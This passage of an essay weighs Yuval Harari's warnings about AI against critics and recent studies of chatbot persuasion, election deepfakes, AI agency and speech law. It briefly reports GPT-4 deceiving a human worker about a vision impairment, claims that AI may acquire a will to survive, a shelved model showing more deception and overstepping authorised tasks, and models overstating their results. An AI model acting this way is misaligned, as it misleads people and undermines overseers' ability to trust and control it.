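He probably did not invent the rest. Quanta Magazine's writer found that his version closely follows the one in OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4, which left out the prompts and the human help, and suspects that a frightening story is good advertising. Those who correct the story have made mistakes too. The magazine had to amend its account of what the humans did four days after publishing it. The blog post *Modern-day Ghost Stories* reports that Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, studied the testers' first report and pointed out how much human support the model received. But the post also says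 that the staff directed GPT-4 to log in to the account, while the transcript shows that the model suggested this.

Another question is whether a text predictor can lie at all. People with poor sight often complain online about CAPTCHAs, so a vision impairment is a statistically likely thing for "Mary Brown" to mention. *Half-Baked Thoughts On Whether We Should Fear AI*, a 2023 Crooked Timber post, tries out the view that GPT-4 never tried to fool anybody and simply generated half of a story about an AI that did. The post was a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, but it also applies to Harari. It includes the obvious answer that a machine that successfully acts out a takeover of the world to the end has taken over the world.

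This is enough for Harari's argument, because his definition of an agent does not require intentions, and the worker was deceived whether or not anything in the computer meant to deceive him. But at Davos in January 2026 Harari went further and said that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive", and the critics have a stronger case against that claim. The usual argument for such a will is that almost any goal is easier to reach if you go on existing. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that this misdescribes intelligence, because a person sent to fetch a coffee does not start by making sure that nobody can stop them. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo went further than Mitchell and said that a machine could care about surviving only if it had something like a body, with parts that depend on one another and can fail; nothing a chatbot writes puts its own existence at risk.

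Harari's points about democracy don't depend on his claim that AI has a will to survive. Mitchell has two big worries about AI. One is that people are using it to make fake information that is "destroying our whole information environment." The other is that people trust AI systems with things they should not. If an AI system had access to a bank account, she said, the results could be catastrophic even if it was only playing a role.

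### A normal technology

The fullest alternative to Harari's picture is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, though it is not a reply to him. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change a great deal, but over decades, because companies, hospitals and laws adapt slowly however fast the laboratories advance. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, and they think people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means.

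Prospect gives an example that supports the critics. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outdo them. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, most of them in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Harari is wrong to tell people that AI is not a tool, and probably wrong about losing control of it. Much of the rest of his argument could stand, because they too worry about polluted information, lost trust and the decline of democracies. They argue that such risks deserve more attention if AI is a normal technology. His proposals also fit their view fairly well. When a bank's software refuses a loan, Harari says the AI decided, while they would say the bank decided to use the software. A law that makes companies liable for their algorithms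 fits the second view.

The writer in *Prospect* is sympathetic to them but questions the word "normal", because it suggests that AI systems behave as understandably as earlier technologies. This is also Harari's best reply. He warns about financial devices that no human can follow, and if a hospital is slow to adopt such a machine, that does not help anyone understand it afterwards.

### Žižek on 2030

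The most recent of these critics starts closest to Harari. In August 2026 the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek (2026), in *HARARI’S 2030s*, answered a short talk in which Harari predicted that the world would be unrecognisable by 2030. Žižek accepts the premise. Language is ceasing to be something people use and is becoming an agent of its own, and with that, he agrees, humanity as we knew it is ending. (He dates its beginning to Stone Age tribes learning to use language about 10,000 years ago, which is far too late. Harari's own *Sapiens* puts the change at around 70,000.)

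Žižek then asks whether a language that nobody speaks is still a language. In his account of the talk, AI will know people better than they know themselves and will make decisions that nobody programmed it to make. He replies that of course people do not know themselves, since they have an unconscious, and that not being transparent to oneself is part of being a subject. He says human decisions are free because at bottom a person can choose nothing, which he connects with Freud's death drive. He leaves open how far AI has any of this.

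Harari can also leave open whether AI has an unconscious. A system does not need one to turn down a mortgage or keep a lonely person talking late into the night, and he has always distinguished intelligence from consciousness. It is harder to answer Žižek's remark that 2030 will also be unrecognisable to the people who endorse Harari's vision of it. If the world is about to change beyond recognition, a fairly detailed description of what it will look like is unlikely to be right. Žižek is no more cheerful than Harari, though. He writes in his subtitle that every big technological breakthrough opens a path to new barbarism.

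## What the evidence shows on the disputed points

### Can AI change political opinions at scale?

If Harari is right, a machine that can converse should change people's politics more than anything they read, and truth should do worse than fiction. But few people will discuss tax policy with a bot, however good it is, if MarkW was right on Econlib that attention is scarce.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments, published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They recruited 76,977 British adults and covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, then rated it again. Compared with a control group, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 points and Grok 3 by 9.1. A ten-point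 shift may mean that many people became somewhat less sure; it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. As Harari would expect, chatting with GPT-4o was more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, by 41%.

The evidence gives less support to Harari's explanation that machines will persuade through intimacy. Telling the models about the person they were talking to added less than half a point to their persuasive effect. In American experiments, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The best of the eight strategies that Hackenburg's team compared was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. However, a nine-minute chat with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor test of intimacy, and someone who has confided in a companion app for a year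 may respond to it quite differently.

Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but GPT-4o's rate fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to concentrate on information. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would persuade the user most, and had the chatbot send that one. An engagement algorithm works in much the same way, with attention as the goal instead of persuasion. Choosing replies this way made a small open-source model about as persuasive as an earlier GPT-4o, and it made open-source models slightly less accurate. The researchers estimated that a system with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinion by 16 points, or 26 among people who started out opposed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

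When the team told a large model to make things up, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more claims eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

Rand was also a senior author of the companion study by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, which tested voters during real campaigns. Two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025, the shift for opposition voters was about 10 points. Americans' opinions of Trump and Harris were probably too firm for a chatbot to shift easily. Even the American effects are large for politics. Vargiu and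 Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that a realistic estimate for political advertising is less than one percentage point of the vote.

Most of the effect wears off. In Lin's study, about a third of it remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, questioned their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the original chats, and found that an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. A chat in January would therefore do little to help a candidate in November, though one in the last week of a campaign might help considerably.

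*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants could sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This suggests that AI might be more useful to campaigns for mobilising sympathisers than for converting opponents.

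"At scale" is the weak part of the claim. These studies paid people to take part, and Rand himself calls getting anyone to engage with a bot a high bar. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that estimated the cost of persuasion by chatbot at $48 to $75 per voter, against $100 by traditional methods. Chatbots were cheaper, but not dramatically so, and the traditional methods still scaled better.

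MarkW's objection is weaker against chatbots that people already choose to use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to them each week, sometimes about politics. Nobody has to lure these people in, and the power then lies with whoever writes the chatbot's instructions.

Harari's other prediction, that truth loses, has had a fairly direct test. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker judged 99.2% of the AI claims they checked to be true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Replications have found smaller effects. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found a fall of about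 12%. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by a separate European team, found a fall of 7 points for Covid theories.

The model made accurate information easy to deliver, but it relied on evidence that people had already collected. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method within days of the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points each time. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on facts and more on advising caution and asking questions.

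The same technique works in reverse. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argue for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. Arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference small enough to be chance, so the experiment showed no clear advantage for either truth or fiction. Participants found the misleading AI more informative and more agreeable, which is roughly what Harari would have expected.

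Other results from these experiments are more encouraging. A correction afterwards more than undid the damage. When the researchers asked people to draft social media posts, the debunking conversations made them far less willing to share the theory, while the misleading ones had little effect. Instructing the standard GPT-4o to use accurate arguments cut its power to mislead by about two thirds. The newer GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy even when told to promote it, whereas three rival models mostly promoted it. Whether a chatbot spreads falsehoods therefore depends a good deal on its developer's choices, which a regulator can at least ask about.

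AI can also inform voters without steering them. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californians a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot's users answered detailed questions better and were less overconfident, but the chatbot had no clear effect on whether or how they voted. Macdonald (2026) describes a Canadian voter-information chatbot that also improved understanding and had little effect on voting intention.

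### Has AI content damaged elections?

In October 2023, a few months after Harari's *Economist* essay, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI-made misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that people who wanted false stories could already find more than they had time to read, so a larger supply would change little. Better fakes would also make little difference, they argued, because crude ones already satisfied people who wanted to believe them.

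Evidence from the 2024 elections mostly supports the critics. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who call AI a normal technology, examined political deepfakes from that year and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Many of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI, by hiring an impersonator or editing real footage. A collection of known deepfakes omits any that nobody noticed, but an unnoticed fake is unlikely to have swung a national election, because it would have had to persuade a great many people without any of them reporting it.

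Romania offers better evidence for Harari's warning. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election, after intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu. Such a campaign fits Harari's complaint about bots and engagement algorithms much more closely than his fear of machine-written stories. How many votes it won remains disputed.

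By the US midterms of November 2026, AI content was no longer rare. Campaigns and their allies had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). That implies spending of roughly $60,000 in 2024, so the multiple is large largely because the starting figure was so small. Republican-affiliated groups were behind about 90% of the ads.

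By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, *Fortune* reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). More than 70% did not disclose the use of AI. Some of the videos used AI only in place of stock footage, but others were deepfakes, including one that showed a Senate candidate in Texas delivering an invented monologue.

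None of this measures the effect on votes. A campaign that generates a picture of a factory instead of licensing a photograph has saved some money, but it might well have bought the same airtime anyway. The experiments also give little reason to expect AI ads to work better than other ads, since the models worked best in conversation, and an ad can't respond to the viewer. The missing labels are a stronger reason for concern. If voters get used to undisclosed fabricated footage, they may stop believing real footage, and a candidate caught on camera can then call the recording a fake. That would support Harari's worry about trust even if the ads didn't change how anyone voted.

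The ad figures also leave out conversation, the more persuasive format. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns reportedly now use AI to exchange text messages with voters.

### Is AI an agent, and has the forecast held?

By late 2026 it was hard to deny that AI systems could both decide and create, as Harari's definition of an agent requires, at least within a task that someone had given them.

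Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving a software project of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. A job of that size involves thousands of small decisions, more than one person could have made in the time. Producing new ideas is a harder test. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old open problem about the cheapest way to connect a network. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers checked, simplified and explained the result.

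AI's ability to invent new methods is uneven. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method to match a recent human-designed one they had not seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and both overstated their results, according to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of these examples and still call AI a tool, because people chose the problems and decided what to do with the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of that position. Reuters reported in September 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*) that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system does what its developers and users intend. The reported problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised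 tasks. A printing press cannot exceed its authority, so this model is harder to describe as a tool. But OpenAI found the problems and withheld the model, which is the kind of ordinary control that Narayanan and Kapoor think will suffice.

Harari predicted that AI would far outdo most people at creating content in five or ten years, but for persuasive writing it took about two. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues matched British participants with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. In a later round, 43 of them had a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. The best performers could win £1,000.

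| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage was largely speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater needed a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. "Sophisticated" may therefore be the wrong word for its persuasion, though even the slowed-down AI was about twice as persuasive as an ordinary member of the public.

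The evidence on literary writing is less settled. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported in 2024 that ordinary readers could not reliably tell AI poems from those of famous poets and rated the AI poems more highly. In a 2025 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, trained writers and AI models imitated well-known authors, and expert readers strongly preferred the human versions in blind comparisons. The experts preferred the AI versions after the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works. The passages were short, so the results may not apply to novels, and none of these comparisons covers video, which Harari also had in mind.

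### Can a law restrict bots without restricting people?

Many American lawyers would agree with Harari that bots have no right to free speech, but would not agree that a legislature can therefore restrict bots without affecting citizens' rights. A book has no rights either, but a government that bans it violates the rights of its author and its readers. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue similarly in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that AI programs have no rights, but that the people who create them may be speaking through them, and that users have a right to receive what the programs produce.

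Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech, though she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, leaving the question open.

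*Kohls v. Bonta* went the other way because there was clearly a human speaker. Christopher Kohls had used AI to make a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad, and he challenged a California law against deceptive election content. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck the law down for violating the First Amendment. He also struck down a companion law requiring large platforms to block or label such material, because it conflicted with the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Harari could say that neither law targeted bots, but his distinction does not cover most of the AI ads of 2026, which also came from human speakers.

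His proposal to make companies liable for their algorithms faces a similar difficulty. Two months before the GPS interview, the US Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform is engaged in expression when it chooses and arranges posts according to its own standards. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. Those feeds are close to the engagement algorithms Harari describes, so the ruling may not block his proposal.

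A disclosure requirement is easier to defend, because it lets the bot keep talking. Since 2019, California has forbidden anyone to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. It also requires labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on synthetic content. The Act scheduled these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks.

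Experiments have produced different results on whether labeling a chatbot as an AI changes its influence. Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and found no difference in how far their beliefs moved. Ballot and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot was a specific kind of person, such as a journalist or a communication student, and this nearly doubled the effect. That result supports Harari's case against counterfeit humans, since the disguise made the chatbot more influential. It also means that an honest label can make a chatbot less persuasive when it is telling people the truth about Covid.
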